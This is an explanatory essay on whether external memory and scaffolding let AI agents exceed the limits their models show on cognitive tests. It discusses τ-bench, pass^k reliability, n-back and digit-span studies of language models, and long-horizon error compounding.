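# Do External Memory and Scaffolding Free AI Agents from the Cognitive Limits of Their Models?

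## What do "bare model", "scaffold" and "decoupling" mean?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers use these models to build AI agents, which are systems that look things up, edit files or change bookings over many steps, with the model's output determining each next step. Researchers also give language models cognitive diagnostics, which are short tests adapted from psychology, for example of working memory, the ability to hold and update information while using it. An agent may still keep track of a long job even if its model scores poorly on such a test, because an agent rarely has to work from the model alone. For example, it may keep notes in a file, the way a person with a poor memory can rely on a good notebook.

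So there are two things one might test. A bare model is a language model answering from its prompt alone, with no tools, no stored notes and no program around it. An agent is a model together with a scaffold, the surrounding program that builds the prompts, runs the tools, manages the history and determines when to stop. Many writers call the scaffold a harness. The AI company Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms, and in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* its engineers point out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model working together. (An "evaluation harness" is something else again: the software that hands out the test tasks and marks the results.)

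Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) make the same point in notation in their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*. They write an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, model and harness, and divide the harness's work into observation, context, control, action, state and verification. In their account, the model proposes the next step, but what it reads, which of its proposals take effect and what is kept for later depend on the harness.

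### One loop, step by step

A customer-service task shows the division of labour. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop in which an agent handles requests from a customer played by a second language model. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. But the shop allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order. If she can't have both, she wants whichever saves her more money.

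In an example run, the scaffold assembles a first prompt from the policy, a list of the available tools and the customer's opening message, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a line of text that names a customer search tool and gives a name and ZIP code as arguments. This text does nothing until the scaffold recognizes it as a tool call and runs the matching function on the shop's database, which returns a customer number. The scaffold adds the call and the result to the history and sends the whole history to the model again. The model then outputs a call for the order details, which the scaffold runs and adds to the prompt along with the result. In τ-bench, this continues until the customer ends the conversation or the agent has taken 30 actions. A checker then compares the database with the one correct end state and looks in the agent's messages for any figures the customer asked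 for.

The model itself keeps no record of the job between calls. The scaffold has to send it everything it needs at step 12 as part of that step's text, and the text has to fit in the context window, which is the most a model can read in one call.

It matters where in the loop a failure arises. In another τ-bench task, a customer wanted to exchange two items. The policy allowed only one use of the exchange tool per order, so the agent was supposed to collect all the items first. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, exchanged one item straight away and could not exchange the other. The scaffold worked correctly and the policy was in the prompt the whole time, so a larger store of notes probably would not have helped.

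The usual baseline for such agents is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". At step *t* the context consists of everything so far, observations *o* and actions *a* in order:

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

and the model produces the next action from it. To this Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, added one kind of output, the "thought": a piece of free text that changes nothing in the environment but stays in the context for later steps to use. In their question-answering experiments the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. In between it wrote thoughts that broke the question into parts, picked out a fact from the last page or proposed a different search. This reason-act-observe loop has since become the standard point of comparison. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, for example, run ten models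 in a ReAct loop and then in the same loop with a scratchpad added.

The plain loop is more than a bare model because it has tools and its thoughts serve as a sort of running record. But that record sits inthe context window, along with every page and database entry the agent has fetched, and it grows until the window is full or the run ends.

Four kinds of addition change this arrangement. A note file holds text that the agent writes in its own words, keeps outside the context window, and reads back later. Context summarization, which many developers call compaction, replaces a long history in the window with a shorter account. A retrieval memory stores past records outside the window and uses search to bring back a few that seem relevant. In a planner-executor scaffold, one model call makes a plan and other calls carry out its steps.

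Such moves are generally called offloading, which means shifting a mental burden, such as remembering, to something outside the mind or the model. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) explain its appeal with an example in the spirit of the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. A shopping list lets the shopper recognize items on a page instead of recalling them, while the shopper's memory stays the same. Zhou and colleagues argue that agents become more reliable in the same way, because an unchanged model faces an easier problem. That seems right as an account of why developers build these tools, but measurements are needed to show how much easier the problem becomes, and for which models.

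### Capability and reliability

An agent can succeed at a task once and fail at the same task the next time, partly because models usually pick their words with some randomness. But in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times with the randomness setting at zero wherever the model allowed it, and agents still often failed some runs of tasks they could solve. Small numerical differences in how the servers carry out the computation are enough to change the course of a run.

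Capability, then, concerns whether an agent can succeed, and reliability concerns how consistently it does so over repeated runs. The usual measure of capability is pass@1, the probability that a single run succeeds. For reliability Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") with τ-bench. It is the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent has run a task *n* times and succeeded *c* times, the estimate for that task is

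C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With 6 successes in 8 runs and *k* = 2, there are 28 pairs of runs, both members succeed in 15 of them, and the estimate is 54%.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It rises with *k* while pass^k falls, so confusing the two reverses the meaning of a result. Khanal and colleagues, for example, print τ-bench's pass^8 figure as "pass@8".

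If every run succeeds with the same probability *p* and no run influences another, pass^k can be calculated from pass@1 as *p*^k. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of passing three runs in a row.

Both conditions matter. If an agent always solves one task and solves another half the time, its average is again 75%, but its pass^3 is the average of 100% and 12.5%, about 56%. In the extreme case, the agent always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, so pass^k stays at 75% for any *k*. Real agents fall in between. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of single runs. By the shortcut, its pass^8 would be 0.612⁸, or 2%. The measured value was just under 25%, which is still low for a shop but about twelve times the shortcut's estimate. Unequal difficulty probably explains the gap, since Yao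 and colleagues found that success rates varied widely across tasks when they ran each retail task at least 40 times with a related model.

Runs can also depend on one another, and external memory adds a new way for this to happen. If a note file survives from one run to the next, a mistake recorded in the first may carry over to the second. An average pass@1 is therefore no substitute for repeating the runs.

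Some researchers use "reliability" more broadly. Rabanser and colleagues include robustness to rephrased instructions, the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence and the severity of its failures. Their measure of consistent outcomes also differs from pass^k. For a task with success rate *p*, it equals (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0 and one that never succeeds scores 1. This measure suits an engineer who wants to know whether failures are repeatable. Pass^k is better for deciding whether to hand over a job, because an agent that always fails scores 0.

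### The question in symbols

Let *D*(*m*) be the score of the bare model *m* on some cognitive diagnostic. Let *R*(*m*, *s*) be the reliability of the agent that combines model *m* with scaffold *s*, measured as pass^k with a fixed *k* on a stated set of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models but used only one scaffold for each of their two task sets, and they caution that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different reliability profiles. A claim that a model "is 60% reliable" is therefore incomplete unless it names the scaffold and the tasks.

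The central question is whether *D*(*m*) still predicts *R*(*m*, *s*) across models when *s* is a scaffold with notes, summaries, retrieval or planning instead of the plain loop. Here is an invented example with four models.

| Model | Diagnostic *D* | *R*, plain loop | *R*, scaffold A | *R*, scaffold B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 20% | 40% | 78% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 40% | 60% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 60% | 80% | 79% |
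| 4 | 0.95 | 80% | 95% | 81% |

In the plain loop, agents whose models score higher on the diagnostic are more reliable. Scaffold A makes every agent more reliable and leaves the models in the same order. A forecast of 40% success for model 2, based on the plain-loop figures, would now be 20 points too low, so the conversion from score to reliability needs redoing. But the higher-scoring model is still much more reliable. A scaffold can therefore help greatly without breaking the link between score and reliability, which is easy to overlook when a developer reports only that a memory tool raised the success rate.

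Under scaffold B, the link practically disappears. Models 1 and 4 were 60 points apart in the plain loop but are 3 points apart here, and the most reliable agent runs on the second-weakest model. Four of the six pairs of models are still in the order of their diagnostic scores, but chance alone would give three on average. With 100 tasks, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of about four points, so the differences under scaffold B could easily be noise.

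The link can also weaken without disappearing. If the reliabilities were 60, 72, 70 and 85%, for example, the diagnostic would still separate the weakest model from the strongest but would be a poor guide to the two in the middle. Decoupling means any such weakening under a given scaffold, and under scaffold B it is complete. Because decoupling concerns the relation between diagnostic results and reliability across models, a single agent can't show it, however well it performs.

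Two situations can be mistaken for decoupling, or can hide the fact that there was nothing to decouple. In the first, the tasks become too easy to compare the models. If a scaffold brings all four models to between 99 and 100%, the diagnostic predicts nothing, but neither would any other property of the models, because almost no differences are left to predict. Harder tasks might restore the old order, and so might a stricter measure. If every task were equally difficult, success rates of 99% and 99.9% in single runs would become 92% and 99% at pass^8.

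A better scaffold also can't weaken the link between a diagnostic and reliability if the diagnostic didn't predict reliability in the plain loop. If a memory test doesn't correlate with the reliability of note-keeping agents, that is not yet evidence that the notes removed the model's limit, because the test may never have measured anything the tasks required. To distinguish these explanations, researchers also need to test the same models on the same tasks in the plain loop, with enough models for a meaningful correlation (four is too few).

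## What do cognitive tests of a bare model measure?

A common test of working memory is the n-back task, in which a person sees one letter at a time and has to say whether it is the same as the letter *n* places earlier. Here is a short 2-back sequence:

| Position | Letter | Letter two back | Correct answer | Kind of trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | none | no match | |
| 2 | F | none | no match | |
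| 3 | B | B | match | target |
| 4 | K | F | no match | ordinary non-target |
| 5 | F | B | no match | lure (matches three back) |
| 6 | F | K | no match | lure (matches one back) |

A person doing a 2-back task has to remember the last two letters in order and drop the older one whenever a new letter arrives. The task therefore tests updating and resistance to lures as well as storage. People usually do much worse on 3-back.

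Span tasks measure how long a list someone can recall. Forward digit span, in which people repeat a list of digits in order, mostly tests storage, and the average person manages about seven. Backward digit span also requires reversing the list, and the average drops to about five. In operation span, people alternate between checking a sum, such as (4 × 2) + 1 = 9, and seeing a letter to remember, then recall all the letters at the end. They have to divide their attention between the sums and the letters, so the score reflects how well they can store things while doing something else.

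In people, working memory scores correlate with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This is one reason to hope that a short letter game could predict performance on other tasks. But people find these memory tasks hard largely because each item disappears after it is shown. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model doesn't have this difficulty, because it can copy from anything still in its context window.

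### A memory limit or a misunderstood task

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the n-back task to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model used in ChatGPT. For each *n* from 1 to 3 they sent it 50 sequences of 24 letters, one letter at a time, with eight matches in each sequence. They scored the answers with *d*′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone separates matches from non-matches:

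*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches the model reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches it reports as matches. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A model that answers "match" as often to non-matches as to matches scores 0. One that answers "match" to 69% of matches and 31% of non-matches scores about 1.

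Gong and colleagues treated a *d*′ of about 1 as the limit of capacity. GPT-3.5 fell to that level at 3-back in three of the four letter versions, including those with feedback and step-by-step reasoning. They concluded that its limit was strikingly similar to the human one and suggested that it might come from the model's architecture. Performance did decline as *n* increased, but the capacity estimate of about 3 depends on the threshold, which they chose to suit the difficulty of the task.

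A more serious problem is that the model may not have been doing the 3-back task at all. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) reused the same letter sequences but had the models name both letters in each answer, for example "k and a are different". An error then shows which letter the model compared with the current one.

Hu and Lewis tested eight models, and all were perfect at 1-back. At 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter in 9% of its answers, GPT-3.5 in 51% and Llama 3.1 70B in 99%. Qwen was still doing the 1-back task, almost flawlessly, despite instructions and a complete demonstration. When Hu and Lewis gave it short practice rounds with feedback, it could not get two answers right in a row in ten attempts. A psychologist who saw a person do this would conclude that the person had misunderstood the instructions.

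Gemma 2 27B, a model in the same middle tier as GPT-3.5, started out doing the 2-back task but drifted into 1-back about halfway through the sequence. To test whether its own mistakes caused the drift, Hu and Lewis planted 1-back answers in its history. The more they planted, the more 1-back answers the model gave afterwards, while planted correct answers had much less effect. Averaged over the whole sequence, the drift gives a score of around 50%, which looks just like the result of limited memory capacity.

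Hu and Lewis claim only that misunderstanding partly explains the low scores. Llama 3.1 70B evidently understood the task, and it still got worse as *n* grew. At 10-back it named the right letter 57% of the time, or 72% after worked examples of increasing difficulty. Its accuracy on the match question at 10-back was also 72% without the extra examples, but answering "different" every time would score 67%. So the task does get harder with distance, but the model isn't limited to three items.

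### CogBattery's comparison with people

Hu and Lewis tested one task on a handful of models. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, compared 54 open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, with people on 13 kinds of psychological experiment. The models come from 23 families and range from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The tasks fall into five groups:

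- working memory: digit span, n-back and operation span
- cognitive control: Stroop, flanker and go/no-go, all of which require ignoring something or holding back a response
- episodic memory: two word-list tests and a test of who supplied a piece of information
- social reasoning: two tests about what characters in stories believe
- metacognition: confidence ratings and wagers on one's own answers

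The human data for each task came from the study that supplied the task. No people took the text versions, so some of the differences between people and models may come from adapting the tasks to text.

On 2-back, people answered "match" to 7.1% of ordinary non-targets, and models did so to 32.8%. Of the 54 models, 39 had a higher rate than people. Like people, models answered "match" more often to lures than to ordinary letters. But people's hit rate was 37 percentage points higher than their rate of "match" answers to lures, while the models' was only 5 points higher.

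A shortage of memory does not easily explain this pattern. A test-taker who loses track of the order should mostly give false alarms on lures, because those letters did appear nearby. Frequent false alarms on ordinary letters look more like a habit of answering "match", or like doing some task other than 2-back. Leaving out 16 models that gave almost the same answer every time barely changed the excess, so constant answers don't fully explain it. Small size doesn't either, because the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more had an even larger average excess, though with a wide margin of error. Hou and colleagues also found the excess among the 32 models that could tell matches from non-matches better than chance, but most of these models were still poor at the task. Only three reached 80% accuracy when matches and non-matches counted equally, and all three write out their reasoning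 before answering.

The wagering task shows that a test can easily measure how models respond to its format instead of the ability it is named after. Models sorted strings of letters by an unstated grammar and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet, including Gemma 3 27B, which always bet low although it was right 87% of the time. When Hou and colleagues relabelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models kept choosing the same letter at least 90% of the time. Their bets seem to have reflected a preference for a letter more than any judgement about the answer. In the separate confidence task, models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones clearly less well than people's confidence ratings did, but the probabilities that models assigned to their answers did so about as well as people's ratings.

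### An open-book exam

In CogBattery's n-back task, the earlier letters stay in the prompt along with the model's earlier answers. The digits in the digit span test and the words in the word-list test also stay in the prompt. Hou and colleagues therefore say of their span scores, "with the history visible, these are not capacity estimates."

In the word-list test, people hear 16 words, recall what they can, and repeat this over five rounds. They recalled 7.2 words in the first round and gained about 1.5 per round. Models recalled 13.5 words in the first round and then got slightly worse. People were learning the list, whereas the models could reread it each round.

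So even a bare model takes these tests with a written record in front of it. A person who could read the digits off a card would also do very well on a digit span test. De Langis and colleagues compared six open-weight models with people. The models repeated 50 digits almost perfectly, and all six also beat rough human baselines on operation span. The researchers conclude from such results that language models generally have larger working memories than people.

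Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) conclude the opposite in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*. They argue that models lack working memory altogether, and they reject n-back and other tests that depend on the context as evidence for it. Gong and colleagues had found a capacity much like the human one. These three positions can't all be right, but much of the disagreement is over whether rereading counts as remembering. If working memory means holding information while using it, a high span score does not show that a model has working memory when the model can reread the list at every step.

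If a test's prompt already contains all the information the model needs, a note file has none to add, so a low score must come from something other than lack of storage. Notes could still help if the model has to work out intermediate results, or if the task grows too long for the context window.

### Do the "working memory" tests belong together?

Digit span, n-back and operation span may not measure a single ability in models, whether or not we call it "capacity". There is some evidence for a shared ability in people. Digit span and n-back correlated at 0.32 in a group of 345 people, but at only 0.08 across CogBattery's models.

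The variation that the models' scores share is mostly related to model size. Hou and colleagues looked for the weighted sum of the 13 scores that captures the most variation between models. This first dimension accounted for 39% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of the parameter count. A weaker second dimension was unstable when they resampled the model families. So if a digit-span score predicted how reliable an agent is, that might simply be because bigger models are better at both, and almost any other test in the battery might have predicted reliability just as well.

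Hou and colleagues tested the groups directly by leaving out one model family at a time. They used the other families to fit a prediction of each task's score from the main dimension of the remaining 12 tasks. They then added the model's average on other tasks in the same group, so the prediction for n-back also used digit span and operation span. This reduced the prediction error for the left-out family by 3%, with a 95% interval from −6% to 6%. Of the 600,600 ways to divide the tasks into groups of these sizes, about one in seven did at least as well as the psychologists' grouping.

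Hou and colleagues caution that the lack of a reliable advantage does not prove that the groups are no better than random ones. But their test had a reasonable chance of detecting an advantage. In simulated data with groups about as coherent as the human ones, the intended grouping was nearly always among the best 5%. The direct comparison between people and models is less conclusive because its margin of error includes zero difference. The panel also has no closed models. With those reservations, it seems safer to treat "working memory" in CogBattery as a label for where the tasks came from than as an ability that models have to different degrees.

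### Results that do not need a capacity

The open-book objection does not apply to the large gap between forward and backward digit span, because the digits are equally visible in both tasks. In CogBattery the gap was 42 percentage points for models and 5 for people. Models did better than people at repeating nine digits forward (75% against 33%) but much worse at reversing three (61% against 96%). The extra difficulty must come from reversing the list or from understanding that the task requires it. The pattern extends beyond small models. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports near-perfect forward recall and a collapse on backward recall in 15 leading models. The models' backward scores correlated with two tests of abstract reasoning, which may again reflect a general difference between stronger and weaker models.

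Tracking a value as it changes is closer to what an agent does with an order or a file. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from the CogBattery group, gave 18 models problems like this one: Leo has 15 points. Carol gives him 2, he loses 2 and then he loses 3. How many does he have? The answer is 12. In the main version, the model had to reply with only the number and could write at most 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left little room to work through the steps.

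The models got 84.9% of single-step sums right but only 31.7% of problems with three, five or seven updates. Accuracy fell from 44.4% at three updates to 0.8% at 100. At 100 updates, 326 of the 360 replies contained exactly one number, which was wrong, so formatting cannot explain most of the failures.

Yet accuracy on the same short problems rose to 88.0% when Hou and colleagues raised the limit to 512 tokens and asked for written steps with the answer on the last line. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 out of 60 to 60 out of 60. It had scored 0 because it ran out of room to answer. All its replies in the main version had hit the 16-token limit, and it also got all 60 right when the only changes were a higher limit and marking by the last number in the reply.

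The results still show that models get worse as updates accumulate when they have to answer without written steps. Hou and colleagues tried written steps only on sequences of up to seven updates, so their figures don't show that writing would restore accuracy on a sequence of 100. The figures also don't show that the models keep a running total. The whole list stays in the prompt and the order of the updates doesn't affect the answer, so a model could add up the changes at the end.

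Old values may also cause errors by interfering with new ones, which psychologists call proactive interference. In Wang and Sun's *Unable to Forget* (2025), the prompt repeatedly overwrites an item's value and the model has to give the last one. They attribute the errors to a working-memory limit separate from context window length. Some of the mistakes in *WMIP* fit this idea. When Hou and colleagues asked for a score after its second update, 47 replies gave the score after the first and 19 gave the final score. But each update changed the score by one point, so a counting error would produce the same wrong answers.

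In a control condition, Hou and colleagues redirected the updates to other people in the problem, so the scores they asked about never changed. Llama 3.3 70B got 53 of 60 such problems right, compared with 4 of 60 when it had to apply the updates, so its main difficulty was evidently not finding the right person in a cluttered prompt. GPT-5.2 got all 60 right in both conditions, so not every model has this weakness.

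Tests of control measure whether a model can follow an instruction when something in the prompt suggests a different answer. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a colour word is printed, for example "red" printed in blue. CogBattery's text version replaces the ink with a colour label. When the word and label conflicted, accuracy fell from 98% to 93% for people and from 93% to 56% for models, mostly because the models answered with the word. In the nine largest models, however, the difference from people was small and could be due to chance. The difference may reappear with longer lists. In a version by Suketu Patel and colleagues that used printed words, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on very short lists to 15% on lists of 40 words, according to Neuroscience News.

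The flanker task, in which one responds to the middle symbol of a row and ignores its neighbours, has given less consistent results. De Langis and colleagues found that models were 40–60% accurate when the neighbours conflicted with the middle letter, while people were at least 93% accurate. In CogBattery, which used arrows, conflict did not reliably hurt models more than people overall, but it did among the 18 models that could do the easy trials. The two sets of results may differ because conflict can't lower a model's accuracy much if the model is already guessing on the easy trials.

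Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task to measure flexibility. People have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes. With the instructions given to people, most of the models that de Langis and colleagues tested sorted about 30% of cards correctly, compared with 77% for healthy adults. The models would have scored roughly the same by picking one of the three rules at random. An inflexible person typically keeps applying the old rule after it changes, but the models rarely made that mistake, because they had not settled on a rule to begin with. The low score is a solid result, but it probably doesn't show inflexibility.

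Written reasoning helped much more on the flanker task than on card sorting. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason before answering scored 91% on flanker trials with conflict, compared with 47% for the original, and used hundreds of tokens to identify a middle letter. On card sorting, it did no better than the original. That task required the model to use feedback to choose a rule and then stick to it. All the feedback it needed was already in the conversation, so a longer record would not obviously have helped.

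## Which internal limits make long tasks fail?

Most cognitive tests are short, while an agent may need hundreds of correct steps in a row. A model that rarely makes a mistake on a single step can still fail most of its long tasks, because the chance of at least one mistake rises quickly with the number of steps.

### From step accuracy to task length

Step accuracy, *p*, is the probability that a model gets one step right. Suppose that *p* is the same at every step, that errors are independent of one another and that a single error ruins the task. The probability of getting *H* steps right in a row is then *p*^*H*. To find how long a task can be if the agent is to succeed with probability *s*, set *p*^*H* equal to *s* and take logarithms:

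*H* · ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so *H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

*H* is the horizon length. With *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5, it is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. Raising *p* to 0.999 increases it to about 693 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude from this formula, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, that small gains in step accuracy can make much longer tasks feasible. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% barely shows on a short test, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. The feasible task is much shorter when reliability matters. As the table shows, an agent that finishes 693-step jobs half the time can manage only 105 steps if it has to succeed 90% of the time. Even a job of 30 actions,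 the most that τ-bench allows, needs a step accuracy of 99.65% for 90% success.

Real agents break all three assumptions. An agent may notice a failed tool call and try again, which makes the formula too pessimistic. The formula is too optimistic if errors become more common as a run goes on. The number of steps also isn't fixed, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The formula is therefore most useful as a baseline. If success falls faster than *p*^*H*, the model has a worse problem than occasional slips.

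### A long task with nothing difficult in it

To measure this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

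They ran Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. By the formula, that corresponds to an average step accuracy of at most 95.5%.

A wrong total at turn 8 makes the total at turn 9 wrong too, even if the model adds correctly. So Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn against the model's own previous total. Accuracy still fell as the turns went by, which means the models were making new mistakes more often, not just carrying old ones forward.

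The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so neither operation alone explains the failures. When the models received the numbers directly and kept a running total, accuracy declined slowly, but it declined much faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

At least four things can go wrong as a task like this gets longer:

- The history may no longer fit in the context window.
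- The history may fit, but the model may use it less well as it grows.
- The model may apply a change wrongly or continue from an outdated value, which is an error in state tracking.
- The model's earlier mistakes may make further mistakes more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

A larger memory store helps only if lack of space is causing the failure. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) argue in *The Horizon Gap* that the number of steps a task needs is independent of the amount of text a model can read at once. A scaffold that summarizes aggressively can let a model with a short context window complete a long task, though the summaries may omit important information.

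### A full window and a poorly used one

A full context window is the easiest of these failures to recognize. In one variant of the running-sum task, Gemma 3 12B had to reason in writing about the ten words it received each turn, and its reasoning stayed in the history. Once the window filled up, the model could not give any answers in the required format.

But models often fail long before that. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models puzzles that required rearranging a row of items by swapping neighbours. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to 50% on puzzles that needed about 28 swaps. That threshold hardly changed when the researchers cut the model's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000.

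Having the text in the context window doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well, either. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question in short problems. With the input padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, about as many as without padding, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

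Distraction does not seem to explain the drop in performance, which also occurred when the padding was blank space and even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the padding. The effect varied widely. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's score on school mathematics fell by 7 percentage points, while a Gemini model's rose by 6.

These are old models, and the best newer ones hold up better. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. On average, a model's overall score was 24.3% lower for the whole range than for lengths up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost 60.5%. Part of the loss may be due to limited context windows, because the test cut out the middle of any input too long for a model.

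A model can also lose one ability and keep another. In the same comparison, GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, but the model scored 98 over the full range on learning from examples in the prompt. Performance depends on difficulty as well as length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several frontier models did well on the simpler tasks at 128,000 tokens but dropped sharply on harder versions. A model's advertised context window is therefore a poor guide to how much history an agent can safely keep there.

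### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A longer run normally contains both more context and more errors. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of the totals in its history were wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100.

When every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, even though the history stayed the same length. Length affected larger models less. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also became less accurate when the history contained mistakes.

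This resembles the n-back experiment in which Hu and Lewis planted 1-back answers and the model then gave more of them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training. A language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its text, and after a record full of mistakes, that may be another mistake.

The effect disappeared in their test of thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Neither did telling models to check their previous total first, which used up the context window sooner and sometimes introduced new errors.

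It isn't clear why thinking helps so much. The training may make models less likely to continue a pattern and more likely to work toward the right answer. The scaffold also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped by keeping it from influencing later ones. The researchers also noticed that the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided the old mistakes by redoing the sum rather than by carrying the total more carefully.

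Thinking also allowed models to do far more within one turn. Sinha and colleagues supplied many words at once and measured the longest list a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. Among the thinking models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. These figures are now out of date, and they don't measure how many separate turns an agent can complete.

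In an appendix to the same study, Sinha and colleagues tested something closer to an agent's memory tools by showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model added correctly. They attribute this to the removal of old mistakes, but removing turns also shortens the context, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

The trick works because the next step of the running sum needs only the latest total and the dictionary. In a τ-bench conversation, by contrast, the last action may depend on a condition the customer gave in the first message. A scaffold that keeps only recent turns would delete that condition.

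How much self-conditioning matters in realistic work is harder to establish. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and looked for a similar pattern, in which agents repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimated that this occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). These percentages are rough, because an agent may also repeat mistakes when its plan is bad.

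### Losing track of the current state

A model can keep a wrong value without making any new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave a ledger of 400 records to Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. For each record, the model had to output the number of records so far, the sum of two numbers, and whether the record's code had appeared before. The count was trivial, and the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

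Serval then changed one count in the history to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, so every later count was wrong. It still added one correctly at each step, so this isn't self-conditioning in the sense of a rising error rate. When a program showed the model the correct count before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

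That result seems to strongly support external memory, but other additions to the context caused errors. When a block of irrelevant text preceded each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs. A list of the codes seen so far helped the model recognize repeats but also made it miscount in all 20 runs. A memory tool can therefore help with one part of a task and harm another, and a single success rate may hide this.

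Even with the irrelevant text present, the model made no counting errors over 200 steps in 20 runs with the exact reminder, compared with errors in 15 runs without it. A single reminder given just after the first error was less reliable, and the count never recovered in 5 of the 15 runs that Serval could analyse. These results come from one small model on an artificial task. The reminder also came from a program that always had the right number, whereas an agent's own notes may be wrong.

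A thinking model can keep track of a much more demanding state. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 32-character code. The tools did the arithmetic over 196 calls, but the model had to pass four large numbers from one call to the next in the right order, and one wrong digit would make the result wrong.

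On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right. If accuracy was the same at every step, those runs got about 99.75% of steps right. Another 71 sessions produced no code. Some were abandoned development runs, and many others stopped early or got stuck in loops. Counting all 105 sessions, the success rate was 20%. The headline claim by Pai and Xian, who work for a company called LeanMCP, of success on "a majority of completed runs" depends on leaving out the sessions that never finished.

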